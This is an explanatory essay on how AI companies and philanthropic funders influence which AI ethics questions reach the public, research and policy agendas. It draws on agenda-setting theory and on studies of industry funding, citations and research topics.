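# How Industry Shapes Which AI Ethics Questions Reach the Public Agenda

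## What agenda-setting means and how an industry can take part in it

Agenda-setting is the process by which one group's attention to issues changes which issues another group thinks are important. Communication researchers have studied it since 1968, mostly by checking whether the issues that fill the news are also the ones voters name as the country's main problems. Political scientists, by contrast, asked how some issues never get considered at all. Both lines of research apply to the public debate about the ethics and safety of artificial intelligence (AI), which could focus on biased hiring software, fraud with cloned voices, who pays when a chatbot injures someone, or whether a future system might escape human control. Newspapers and legislatures cannot take up every issue at once, and the companies that build AI have a financial interest in which ones get attention.

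### Three agendas

The *public agenda* is the set of issues that the public considers important at a given time. The *media agenda* is the set of issues that news outlets cover, ranked by how much attention each gets. The *policy agenda* is the set of issues that lawmakers and officials are actively considering.

The communication scholar Maxwell McCombs, in *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, describes how researchers usually measure public and media attention. For the public agenda, pollsters ask some version of an old Gallup question about the most important problem facing the country. For the media agenda, researchers count coverage over a week, a month or a year. (For the policy agenda, they can count hearings, bills or official strategy papers.) McCombs uses the word "agenda" purely descriptively, without implying that an editor is pursuing a plan, since the ranking results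 from many daily decisions by different journalists.

A respondent who answers "artificial intelligence" to the Gallup question hasn't specified whether they are worried about unemployment, deepfakes or extinction, let alone about a narrower question such as whether injured users should be able to sue. The poll can therefore record rising concern about AI without showing which questions about it concern people.

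### The Chapel Hill study and the problem of cause

McCombs and his colleague Donald Shaw ran the first empirical test during the 1968 US presidential campaign and published it in 1972. They interviewed 100 registered voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not yet chosen a candidate, because undecided voters seemed the most likely to be open to campaign news. The main question was "What are you most concerned about these days?", and the interviewers told people to answer regardless of what politicians were saying.

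McCombs and Shaw also coded the coverage in nine newspapers, news magazines and television newscasts that served the town. They sorted both the answers and the stories into five issues: foreign policy, law and order, fiscal policy, public welfare and civil rights. They compared how much weight the voters as a group gave each issue with how much the press gave it. The correlation for prominently placed stories was about +.97, where +1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

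That number is less impressive than it looks, because only five issues were ranked. It also came from a single comparison between the pooled voters and the pooled press, so it could not show that any one person's reading had changed their mind. There are at least three possible explanations for it. Editors may have led voters, or they may have followed them by printing what they thought readers already cared about. Or the Vietnam War and the riots of 1968 may have alarmed voters and journalists at the same time.

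Hundreds of later studies repeated the comparison, and McCombs reports that most found correlations of +.50 or better. Some followed attention over time, which gives slightly better evidence that the press influences the public. In Buenos Aires in 1997, the correlation between the public's issues and those of five newspapers rose from +.43 in September to +.80 as the October election approached. This looks like voters learning from the press, but voters and newspapers could both have been reacting to the same campaign.

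In *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) altered newscasts to test whether coverage of a problem causes viewers to consider it more important. They paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, $20 to watch what looked like recordings of the previous evening's network newscast on four consecutive days. In the first experiment, 13 people saw newscasts with a total of 18 minutes of added stories about weaknesses in American defence, and 15 people saw newscasts with no defence stories. Everyone rated the importance of eight national problems before the viewing began and again a day after it ended. Defence rose from sixth place to second among those who saw the added stories and kept the same rank in the other group.

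A second experiment found the same kind of shift for defence and pollution, but not for inflation. The researchers attributed the exception to viewers' already high rating of inflation, 18.5 out of 20, which left little room for an increase. The groups were tiny, and the final questionnaire came only 24 hours after the last broadcast. Still, the experiments showed, as the Chapel Hill study could not, that news coverage can change what people think is important. They did not establish how large the effect is outside a converted university office, or how long it lasts.

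Agenda-setting does not always work. McCombs gives the example of the scandal over President Clinton and Monica Lewinsky, which saturated American news, though most of the public did not judge Clinton's performance in office by it. He explains the variation by people's "need for orientation". People who find a topic irrelevant mostly ignore coverage of it, and people who find it relevant but feel they already understand it respond moderately. The effects are strongest among people who think a topic matters and are unsure about it. In one set of election data, the correlation between newspapers' issues and voters' issues was +.29 among people with a low need for orientation and +.68 among those with a high one. This evidence comes from elections, but if the pattern carries over to AI, which many people find both important and baffling, news coverage should have more influence there than on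 a familiar subject like the price of groceries.

### Framing, and who supplies the material

An issue on the public agenda can still be presented selectively. *Framing* means presenting an issue so that some causes, culprits and remedies stand out more than others. In Robert Entman's 1993 definition, which researchers still use, a frame selects some aspects of a situation and so promotes one account of the problem, its cause, its moral character and its remedy.

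Suppose a chatbot recommends a dose of a painkiller that puts a user in hospital. A reporter could describe this as misuse by someone who ignored the on-screen warning and treated a general-purpose program as a doctor. The remedy would be clearer warnings and better public education. The reporter could also describe it as a product defect, because the company could foresee that its chatbot would give medical advice and did not make it safe. The remedy would then be compensation and a redesign. Or the reporter could describe it as a technical flaw, in which the model "hallucinated", or produced fluent false text, as such models sometimes do. In that case the remedy would be more research, quite possibly by the same company. Every fact in all three versions might be true, but only the product-defect version leads readers directly to the question of who should pay.

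McCombs treats framing as agenda-setting applied to the aspects, or attributes, of an issue. The press emphasises some attributes and skips others. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Research*, describe how the field expanded from studying the prominence of issues to studying the prominence of their attributes, which brought it closer to work on framing. McCombs cites a correlation of +.78 between how Japanese newspapers covered eight aspects of global environmental problems and how Tokyo residents thought about them. Such correlations are similar to those for whole issues, and they leave the same doubt about whether coverage shapes public opinion or follows it. Research on AI therefore has to measure both how much coverage an issue gets and which attributes that coverage includes, since "AI safety" might rank high in the news while compensation for injured people hardly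 figures in the stories about it.

Reporters and officials often get their frames from whoever makes their work easiest. In the 1982 book *Beyond Agenda Setting*, Oscar Gandy used the term *information subsidy* for ready-made material, such as a press release, a report or an expert quote, that makes one side's account easier to use. Gandy's reasoning is economic. Gathering information takes time and expertise, and a reporter on deadline or a legislative aide with a dozen subjects to cover has little of either. If a company supplies a clear report and an engineer who returns calls within the hour, its version takes less effort to use, so people use more of it. The company doesn't have to lie or pay the reporter for this to happen.

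Advocacy groups and universities also provide information subsidies, but AI companies differ in holding much of the underlying evidence, including usage logs, internal tests and user complaints. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "information management" for companies sharing such material selectively, withholding it or misleading officials with it. A person hurt by a chatbot usually has a transcript of one conversation, while the company can check whether the same thing happened to other users and choose not to publish what it finds.

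### Keeping a question off the agenda

So far the companies have been competing for attention. They could also benefit if a question never came up.

The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider provided a basis for studying agenda-setting in a 1957 address to the American Political Science Association. *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (Schattschneider, 1957) argued that any modern society has billions of potential conflicts, but only a few become significant. One reliable way to stop a conflict from growing is to provide no arena for it and no public body with the power to act on it. Institutions are never neutral, because every form of organisation favours some conflicts and suppresses others, which Schattschneider called the "mobilization of bias". *The Displacement of Conflicts* (Schattschneider, 1960) summarised the result: "Some issues are organized into politics while others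 are organized out."

According to *The semisovereign people*, the 1960 book that contains the displacement chapter, the outcome of every conflict depends on its *scope*, meaning how much of the audience joins in. The side that is winning a private dispute would like to keep it private, because the losing side has reason to bring in more people. If a chatbot company's terms of service send an injured user to confidential arbitration, the dispute stays between the two of them, and the company has the better lawyers. A televised hearing on the same injury could draw in the public.

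Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz turned this into a concept that researchers could try to apply. They were responding to Robert Dahl, who had studied who prevailed on key issues in New Haven politics and concluded that no single elite was in charge. They objected that Dahl had looked only at issues that were already public. A *non-decision* is a use of power that keeps an issue from being considered, rather than defeating it once it is. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) defines the situation as one in which dominant values, accepted rules, existing power relations and the instruments of force prevent a grievance from growing into an issue that calls for a decision. For example, a committee that votes down an AI liability bill has made a decision, but if an aide drops the idea before drafting anything because everyone knows that such bills never pass, no decision is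 made on the bill.

A grievance can stay off the agenda without anyone rejecting it, as happened in Springdale, a small town studied by Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman. The school administrators there had real grievances, but they kept quiet because they knew that rural values prevailed in the town, that it settled everything by unanimous vote, and that few of its leaders were professionals.

Dahl's view of power covers open conflict, and Bachrach and Baratz add grievances that people hold but cannot get heard. Steven Lukes (2012), summarising a theory he first set out in the 1970s, adds cases where people have no grievance because power has shaped what they believe and want. In this "three-dimensional" view, the powerful need not intend this effect, or even act. Applied to AI, the view would cover users who never think of complaining about a chatbot's medical advice because they have come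 to believe that checking it is entirely their own job.

Perhaps those users are right, though. Lukes concedes that shaped consent is hard to tell from genuine consent when there is no visible conflict. People may also limit their desires to what seems feasible, as the philosopher Jon Elster argued, or hide their dissent, as the anthropologist James Scott found among slaves and serfs. Dowding (2006), in *Three-Dimensional Power*, thinks we can distinguish people who dominate others knowingly from those who do so without realising it, and treats the difference as a moral one. This difference matters for companies too, because a public relations team that plans to make injuries look like user error is doing something different from engineers who sincerely see a technical problem and describe it that way.

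The standard objection to this is that nobody can observe a non-event. Countless things fail to happen in politics every day, and a researcher who can choose which of them are suspicious can find hidden power anywhere. Bachrach and Baratz anticipated this objection and agreed that a non-decision is invisible, but said that a researcher can still study the process by observing the latent issue and the bias that affects it. In Springdale, for instance, a researcher could ask the administrators what was bothering them and why they had kept it to themselves.

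That reply works when the silent people know what they are silent about, so it defends Bachrach and Baratz better than it defends Lukes. It also leaves open who silenced them. Geoffrey Debnam complained in *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) that the concept of nondecisions does not distinguish covert control by particular people from a general bias in the system. If American legislators neglect some question about AI harm, companies may have pressured them, the committee calendar may have been full, or existing law may have seemed good enough. Matthew Crenson, who compared cities' neglect of air pollution, offered a way to narrow down such possibilities. Researchers can learn very little about why a question was neglected without some comparison of this kind.

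### How problems, proposals and politics meet

Government may not act on a question even when everybody is discussing it. The best-known explanation for this is in John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe Kingdon's model as an explanation of policymaking under ambiguity, when people can think about the same problem in more than one way. The model has three partly independent "streams" of activity.

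In the problem stream, people use dramatic events, statistics or feedback from existing programmes to turn a condition into a problem that seems to demand action. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals and discard those that look unworkable, unaffordable or unacceptable to prevailing values. The politics stream includes public mood, interest-group pressure and the make-up of the government. A proposal has its chance when the three streams come together in a "window of opportunity", often with the help of a policy entrepreneur, someone who pushes a favoured solution and waits for a problem to attach it to. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that most windows close before anyone exploits them. The solution usually has to exist beforehand, because attention can move on before officials have time to design one.

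A company that dislikes a proposal can oppose it in several ways. After a widely reported injury involving a chatbot, for example, it can dispute that the injury is part of a pattern, say that the proposed remedy is technically impossible, have a milder bill ready, or wait for the news to turn to other subjects.

Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, applied Kingdon's model to 63 strategic AI documents that the US federal government published or collected between 2016 and 2020. The documents often mentioned ethics in broad statements, but the events and statistics they cited were overwhelmingly about economics and geopolitics, and the ethical language often failed to turn into specific policies. Privacy did comparatively well. Schiff tentatively suggests that this is because privacy seems to have technical fixes, whereas a remedy for inequality would challenge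 values that American policymakers hold. The pattern shows that a topic can be mentioned often in policy documents and still lead to few proposals, but it doesn't prove that companies caused this. The documents also predate ChatGPT.

A policy idea that reaches the agenda may still not be adopted. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), a review of this research by the think tank Brookings, counts an idea as successful only when officials choose it over competing ideas and formally adopt it. A bill that dies in committee has still been on the agenda, so a count of enacted laws is a poor measure of what lawmakers considered.

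### Liability, accountability and ordinary participation

*Liability* is a legal duty to compensate for harm or face a penalty for it. *Accountability* is broader and means being required to explain one's conduct to someone who can impose consequences, such as a court, regulator, parliament or board of directors. A company whose chatbot has hurt someone might have to explain its safety testing to a regulator but owe the injured person nothing, or it might pay a confidential settlement and explain very little.

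A researcher who counts "accountability" and "liability" as one topic will miss cases where the first replaces the second. If executives call for accountability in every speech but mean published principles and voluntary audits, the topic will seem well covered even though nobody is discussing who would pay an injured user.

Not every such speech is sinister. A company that warns about a danger in its own product is trying to influence the agenda, but the warning may benefit everyone. Wei and colleagues, who study how industry influence on AI policy goes wrong, write that some industry participation is inevitable and desirable because it can give regulators the technical knowledge and insight into companies that they need. They reserve the term "regulatory capture" for policy outcomes against the public interest that result from industry influence. They also acknowledge that the public interest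 is often ill-defined and that people disagree about what AI regulation is for.

It therefore helps to ask separately whether a company changed the agenda and whether the change did harm. A company's record of wins is weak evidence even that it has power over the agenda. Bachrach and Baratz borrowed the "rule of anticipated reactions" from Carl Friedrich to explain why. If a president sends Congress only bills that Congress already likes, they will all pass, but this doesn't show that the president has power over Congress. Lobbyists who ask only for what legislators were going to do anyway will also get what they ask for, whether or not they have any influence.

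### Routes open to an industry

An AI company can take part in agenda-setting through research, the news and policymaking. It can fund academics, hire them, or give them the computing power and data their work requires, which makes the questions it supports easier to study. It can give journalists information subsidies, interviews and early access to products. In policymaking, it can lobby, testify, answer official consultations and recruit former officials.

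Wei and colleagues distinguish direct influence on policymakers from indirect influence, which passes through academics, the press, private standard-setters or the public. Indirect influence requires industry to affect one of these groups and that group to affect policymakers, and evidence of one effect is not evidence of the other. For example, a grant may change what a professor studies without any legislator hearing of the results.

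Framing can spread through all of these routes at once. Suppose the company in the painkiller case publishes a technical paper that classifies the bad advice as a hallucination. A reporter uses the word in a headline, and a committee aide who has read the article invites two machine-learning experts to the hearing but no injury lawyer.

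## How company money and staff affect which questions researchers study

A company that wants people to see a chatbot's bad medical advice as a technical flaw, as in the painkiller example, can give money, jobs or access to its models to researchers who already think hallucination is the interesting part of the problem. It doesn't have to ask anyone to falsify data. With that support, the researchers will publish more, and a reporter who looks up the subject will find more papers about hallucination than about who should pay the patient.

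In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) describe how technology companies can affect a body of research even when every paper in it is sound. Their cases come mostly from social media, where leaked documents have exposed a good deal of the companies' internal research.

### Money, jobs and access

A company can influence which questions get studied by choosing whom to fund. Bak-Coleman and colleagues use the term *industrial selection* for when a company picks, from a varied pool of scientists, those whose views and methods already suit it, and doesn't interfere in their work. Suppose ten university labs study injuries involving chatbots, three focusing on model errors and seven on product design, warnings or compensation. A company gives each of the first three a large grant. Nobody changes their mind, but those labs can now take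 on more students and publish more papers, and some of the students will become professors who review other people's work. In a decade, the typical expert on chatbot injuries may study model errors. Something like this happened in heart medicine. Drug companies backed researchers whose methods tended to make drugs for irregular heartbeat look safe and effective, and many of those researchers became prominent.

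Hiring has a similar effect. Professors who join an AI company mostly work on what the company needs. Those who later return to a university bring publications based on data their colleagues never had, which helps them get good posts.

Companies can determine research questions more directly by controlling access to data. In the mid-2010s, most social media companies let academics download large amounts of data through an official interface. They restricted this access after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' data. X later told some researchers to delete the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month. Even before the restrictions, the data covered what users posted and shared but included very little about what the companies chose to show them, so researchers studied users' behavior.

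In AI research, the scarce resource is often the model. Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023), in *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*, took a random sample of 100 papers from the 2022 meeting of EMNLP, a leading conference on language technology. Of these, 87 used at least one pre-trained model, which is a model that has already been trained on a large body of text and that others can adapt. Companies produced nearly all of these models. Industry produced only 13.3% of the 2022 papers in the field's main archive, but its share of the models, datasets and earlier results that the sampled papers relied on was more than three times as high. Aitken and colleagues stress that this doesn't prove corporate capture. An academic who builds on a company's model may have chosen the question freely, but it has to be one that the model can help answer.

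Companies also control what happens to their own findings, since their scientists generally sign nondisclosure agreements and need permission to publish. Four Meta employees gave the US Congress internal documents to support their allegation that the company had hidden research on risks to children. They said Meta's lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data about children who used its virtual-reality headsets. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

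Publishing only successes can also mislead. Suppose a company tests twenty methods of making its chatbot refuse dangerous requests, nineteen fail, and it publishes a paper on the one that worked. The paper may be accurate, but outsiders will think the problem is easier than it is. Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew of no Facebook publication about a failed or backfired attempt to reduce hate speech, though they thought it likely that the company had made such attempts.

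The choice of statistical standard also matters. When Meta's researchers looked for benefits to users' well-being, they counted a result as significant if there was less than a 10% probability of getting one that strong when no real effect existed. A joint study with academics on the 2020 US election used a stricter standard. It found 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform, and the probability of a result that strong without a real effect was 1.5%. Correcting for the number of outcomes tested raised the probability to 7.6%, so the researchers did not treat the effect as significant, although it would have met the 10% threshold. Correcting for many outcomes is good practice, so the lenient threshold in the well-being research is the more questionable choice. The danger is that a company will apply strict standards when testing for harms and lenient ones when testing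 for benefits.

Finally, companies sponsor the conferences where researchers meet. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) found that at least two large technology companies had been among the highest-paying sponsors of NeurIPS, the top machine learning conference, every year since 2015. All but one of the conference's workshops on ethics or fairness between 2015 and 2019 had an organiser who worked, or had recently worked, at such a company. FAccT, a conference on the social effects of technology, took money from Google in each of the three years the paper covered.

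A sponsor doesn't choose the papers, but a workshop organiser can choose the speakers and the topic. Abdalla and Abdalla mention a workshop run by Google researchers that focused more on protecting data from attackers than on privacy as a human right. The organisers may simply have chosen what they knew about. The sponsorship lists show who paid and who organised, but include no example of a conference dropping a topic to please a sponsor.

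### Distraction science

*Distraction science* is sound research on one cause of a harm that draws attention away from another cause. Freeborn and O'Connor (2025) point out in *Industrial Distraction* that this research can mislead the public even when it is accurate and, as is often the case, of high quality. Coca-Cola, for example, has funded extensive research on the link between a sedentary lifestyle and obesity. The link is real, but people who hear a lot about exercise may think less about sugar.

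This can mislead careful readers as easily as careless ones. A reader might know that false stories are spreading on a platform and think of two possible causes, the platform's ranking algorithm and careless sharing by users. For simplicity, the reader assumes that each cause has a 50% chance of being at work, independently of the other, and that either is enough to produce the problem. There are then four equally likely combinations: both causes, only the algorithm, only the users, or neither. Since false stories are spreading, the reader can rule out "neither". The algorithm is at work in two of the remaining three combinations, so the probability that it is a cause rises from 50% to 67%.

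Then a company funds an excellent study, which proves that users share carelessly. This rules out "only the algorithm" and leaves two combinations, careless sharing alone and both causes together, so the probability that the algorithm is at work drops to 50%. The study and the reader's reasoning are both correct. But if both causes are actually at work, the reader's estimate for the algorithm is now further from the truth, because nobody paid for the study that would have raised it again.

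In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had recently worked for, collaborated with or received funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had such a tie, so a fairly small group appeared on many papers.

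The researchers then sorted the papers into five topics by the earlier work they cited. Company ties were unusually common in research on users who share misinformation and sparse in research on platform dynamics, which is more likely to find harms caused by the platforms themselves. Misinformation sharing also had nearly twice as many papers as platform dynamics, even though its papers had half as many citations on average.

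Companies might fund research on users rather than platforms to distract attention from the platforms, or because they sincerely want users to share fewer false stories. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't tell whether industry ties changed researchers' priorities or companies picked researchers whose priorities already suited them. In either case, a policymaker who reads the leading journals will find more about users than about platforms.

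### The tobacco comparison

Much of the worry about company funding draws on the history of tobacco. In 1954, after magazines began to report the link between smoking and lung cancer, American tobacco companies placed a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with those who protect public health. They also set up a body, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, to fund independent scientists. By 1986 the council claimed to have spent over $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers.

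Those were real papers, and many were good. But most of the money went to research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. The people in charge of the grants, usually lawyers, refused proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous and looked for other possible causes of lung cancer, including keeping pet birds. The funding was also useful in court. At a 1990 liability trial in Mississippi, jurors saw a list of every university and medical school the Council had supported.

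Abdalla and Abdalla used this history to decide what to look for in the technology industry. They went through the published CVs of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They could establish the funding of 33 professors with at least one paper on AI ethics, and 19 of them (58%) had at some point received money directly from a large technology company. Another 16 AI ethics researchers had published too little about their funding to classify, and including them in the total lowers the share to 39%. If graduate fellowships and past jobs also count, the number with industry funding rises to 32 of the 33.

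About 58% of the professors who worked on AI ethics had company funding, the same share as among professors who worked on AI of any kind (48 of 83). Companies were apparently no keener to fund ethicists than other AI professors, which counts against the idea that they were singling out their potential critics. An ethicist who depends on a company still has a conflict of interest, whatever the company's motive was.

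The analogy has other limits, several of which Abdalla and Abdalla raise themselves. Litigation forced the tobacco companies to hand over documents that revealed their intentions. No comparable collection exists for technology companies, so Abdalla and Abdalla make no claim of intent. They also accept that most people think technology has done more good than harm, and that it is much harder to trace a social injury to an algorithm than a death to cigarettes. Smoking also had one dominant harm, so a grant to study pet birds was plainly a grant to study something else. AI has many uses and many possible harms, and a company that funds research on biased lending software may be funding the right work.

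A company can influence even ethicists it doesn't pay, by releasing products that need fixing. An ethicist who spends three years measuring bias in a hiring program does useful work but has less time to ask whether employers should use such programs at all. The company gets a technical question its engineers can answer. In the early 2020s, several ethicists complained that their field was spending too much time on problems created by the industry and too little on who holds power over people affected by AI. The complaint partly reflects political priorities, and people who think biased software is more urgent will not share it.

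### How academics describe the pressure

For *A Study of Industry Influence in the Field of AI Research*, Berman, Williams and Cohen (2024) interviewed 90 members of university AI networks in the US, the UK and Australia between May 2022 and March 2023. They asked the academics whether company money had changed what anyone studied, which counts of grants can't show.

Some of the academics said they had adjusted their research agendas to match industry's interests. Others had kept the same research questions but described their work so that it looked closer to those interests. Several were afraid that companies would lose interest in their research and stop investing in it.

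Much of the pressure came from governments and universities. National funders and university managers reward research with "impact", which in practice they take to mean applied work with outside partners, so an academic who can bring in a company is more likely to be promoted. Academics on insecure contracts also need to stay employable in industry. One scholar in the humanities or social sciences described a "pragmatic choice" to "shape a research agenda that could get funded". Another had watched humanities researchers relabel themselves as AI ethicists because public money for the humanities was shrinking and large corporations had announced that they needed ethicists.

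Berman and colleagues don't report how many of their 90 participants had changed their research agendas. These participants had already joined networks with "AI" in the description, so they were probably more used to industry money than the average professor. Interviews can also only reveal influence that participants have noticed. A researcher who became fascinated by hallucination during a company internship would truthfully say they chose the topic freely.

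### What companies and universities publish

If company interests strongly affect what researchers study, the effect should be visible in what they publish. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). Most were found through OpenAlex, an open research database, and others on Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites.

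To find the papers on safety and reliability, the team first searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias", "governance" and "benchmarking", which cut the collection roughly in half. They then had an OpenAI language model check the remaining papers (the paper is inconsistent about which model). That left 1,178 papers, 795 from universities and 383 from companies. The model also put each paper into one of eight categories, including alignment, testing and evaluation, ethics and bias, and post-deployment risks. For most of the analysis, the team divided credit for joint papers, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

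The study found that the companies increasingly concentrated on work done before a product's release, mostly testing and alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend). Research on ethics and bias was far more prominent at the universities. The companies' choices also had more influence than their output would suggest. With credit divided among contributors, they had 1,527 generative AI papers to the universities' 3,578, but about 120,000 citations to the universities' 79,000.

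The line between "before release" and "after release" is less clear than these results suggest. The alignment category had "pre-deployment" in its name, so every alignment paper counted as pre-deployment research, including some on chatbots that flatter their users. When the team used AI models to check the testing papers separately, only about 15% to 35% dealt substantially with products in use, and the share was about the same for companies and universities.

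Strauss and colleagues therefore also searched all the generative AI papers for words associated with high-stakes uses and risks. About 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers contained them. The table gives the number of papers on each topic, after credit is divided, and their share of all generative AI papers.

| Topic | University papers | Share of university total | Company papers | Share of company total |
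|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 1.5% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 | 1.5% | 8 | 0.5% |
| Finance | 36 | 1.0% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Accuracy and hallucination | 28 | 0.8% | 24 | 1.6% |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 0.4% | 6 | 0.4% |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 0.4% | 5 | 0.3% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 0.4% | 7 | 0.5% |
| Copyright | 3 | 0.1% | 2 | 0.1% |

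The universities' lead comes almost entirely from medicine, misinformation and finance. Universities and companies have about equal shares on persuasion, disclosure and copyright, and the companies' share is twice as high on accuracy. Strauss and colleagues classed only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers as safety and reliability research, so part of the universities' lead probably comes from papers that simply apply AI to hospitals or markets rather than study its risks. The search also depended on particular words, which for medicine included "hospital" and "clinician", so it could have missed a paper that referred to "patients" and "doctors" instead.

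If commercial interest were the main reason these topics get so little attention, we would expect a larger gap than the one between 4% and 6%. Universities don't sell chatbots or face lawsuits over them, yet 94% of their papers were also about something else. The most likely explanation is a cause that affects both groups. For instance, academics usually can't see how people use commercial chatbots, and reviewers in language technology favor improvements on standard tests.

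However, industry could be influencing both groups. The sample includes MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, three of the four universities where Abdalla and Abdalla found so many professors with company money. If companies had influenced academics as much as their own staff, the gap between the two groups would also be small. The comparison is therefore weak evidence either way, and a better one would need academics without company ties.

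Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a philosophy that emphasises catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that AI causes mass death, human extinction or loss of human control. Both explanations are plausible, but the team tested neither. Three foundations funded their work, and foundations can also have preferences about research topics.

### Citations as a measure of influence

Companies might also steer a field by producing work that other researchers follow. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and colleagues (2025) examined 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. They identified funders from the papers' acknowledgments. The share of papers with industry funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. These are low estimates, because authors sometimes forget to mention a funder and much of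 what companies provide, such as computing power, isn't money.

The median industry-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers with no funding listed. This large difference is better evidence than the percentages in Gnewuch and colleagues' abstract, which says that 12% of industry-funded papers achieve high citation rates, against 4% of papers with other funding. Those percentages match each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. The h-index is the largest number *h* for which *h* papers have at least *h* citations each. It was 570 for the 4,801 industry-funded papers and 893 for the 25,190 papers with other funding, so industry-funded papers needed fewer citations to count as highly cited. Dividing by the number of papers also favours the smaller group, because the h-index normally grows more slowly than the number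 of papers.

The paper's title also mentions "greater insularity". Industry-funded papers cite one another about 2 percentage points more than the average across the three groups, but the margin is even larger for publicly funded papers and for unfunded papers. The overall correlation between funding type and citations was only 0.133. Gnewuch and colleagues read this as 13.3% of the variation in citations, though the usual method is to square the correlation, which gives less than 2%.

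Even with better statistics, citation counts would be hard to interpret. Thousands of researchers cite the paper that introduced PyTorch, a programming library created at Meta, because they used the library. The count doesn't show whether any of them used it to study the harms of Meta's products. Citations are decent evidence of whose work other researchers find useful or can't avoid mentioning, but they don't help identify questions that nobody wrote about.

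### What companies are well placed to study

Companies may concentrate on alignment and testing because they are good at it. Alignment research often requires access to a model's inner workings and enough computing power to retrain it, and few universities have either. Hospitals are better places than AI companies to find out whether a chatbot misleads patients. If everyone studies what they are best equipped to study, companies will publish little about hospitals even if nobody suppresses that research.

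Industry research has also been valuable. In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chesterman and Loy (2026) describe the unease at universities when Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on protein structure done at the company. Chesterman and Loy conclude that universities shouldn't try to compete at the technological frontier and should put more effort into judging the quality of research and acting as a counterweight to private interests. Aitken and colleagues cite evidence that academics with industry funding publish more and can take up more novel topics. Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2025) mostly list dangers, but even they reject a complete separation of universities from industry, because collaboration gives academics data they could not otherwise get and brings their ideas into products.

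The innocent explanation is less convincing for research on products in use. Companies hold the usage logs and user complaints, so they are better equipped than anyone else to do this research. Anthropic, for example, has built a tool called Clio that analyses conversations with its chatbot while protecting users' privacy, though Strauss and colleagues note that it left out business customers. They suggest that one reason for companies' general reluctance is that detailed logs could contain evidence of bias, leaks of private information or manipulation, which companies don't want plaintiffs to have. Privacy is also a legitimate reason to keep logs closed, and outsiders can't easily tell which reason explains a company's decision.

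The table gives slight evidence that business interests affect which questions companies study. Accuracy is the only topic on which companies were clearly ahead, and a company that studies hallucination is also improving its product, because customers dislike false answers. A chatbot that people find hard to stop using may be good for business. Companies can measure how long users keep talking and how often they come back, which universities usually can't, but Strauss and colleagues found no paper from either group on addiction or on users forming relationships with chatbots.

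## How philanthropic funders affect which risks get attention

Researchers can ask foundations to fund studies that no company will pay for. A foundation that worries about a particular risk can also fund a campaign group that warns about it, an adviser who explains it in a senator's office and a reporter who writes about it. These people make one another's work easier, because the reporter can quote a study and the adviser can pass around an article. Much of this is an information subsidy, which the foundation can provide without writing anything itself.

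Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) gives an example. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about catastrophic risk, gave the think tank RAND $5.5 million to study "potential risks from advanced AI". The same month, RAND scientist Jeff Alstott was circulating a plan to require companies to get a licence before developing advanced AI, which he said he had already shared with about 40 congressional staff members. In September Alstott testified to a Senate panel about existential risk, and Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

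RAND said the money did not affect its recommendations. The dates give this some support, since Alstott was already showing people his plan in the month the grant arrived. But a foundation can affect which risks get attention without changing anyone's mind, by picking people who already agree with it and helping them be heard more often, as drug companies did when they backed certain heart researchers.

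### Two groups of funders

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its founders were sympathetic to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to help others as much as possible and has long treated AI as a possible cause of human extinction. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the foundation committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. In 2026 it was on track to commit more than $1 billion, including $352 million in August.

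Other funders concentrate on rights, labour and present harms. In October 2025 ten of them, including Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and Omidyar Network, formed Humanity AI, a coalition that the MacArthur Foundation described as a $500 million, five-year initiative. The coalition's first pooled grants, announced in May 2026, came to just over $18 million, including $10 million for applicants it had yet to choose, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026).

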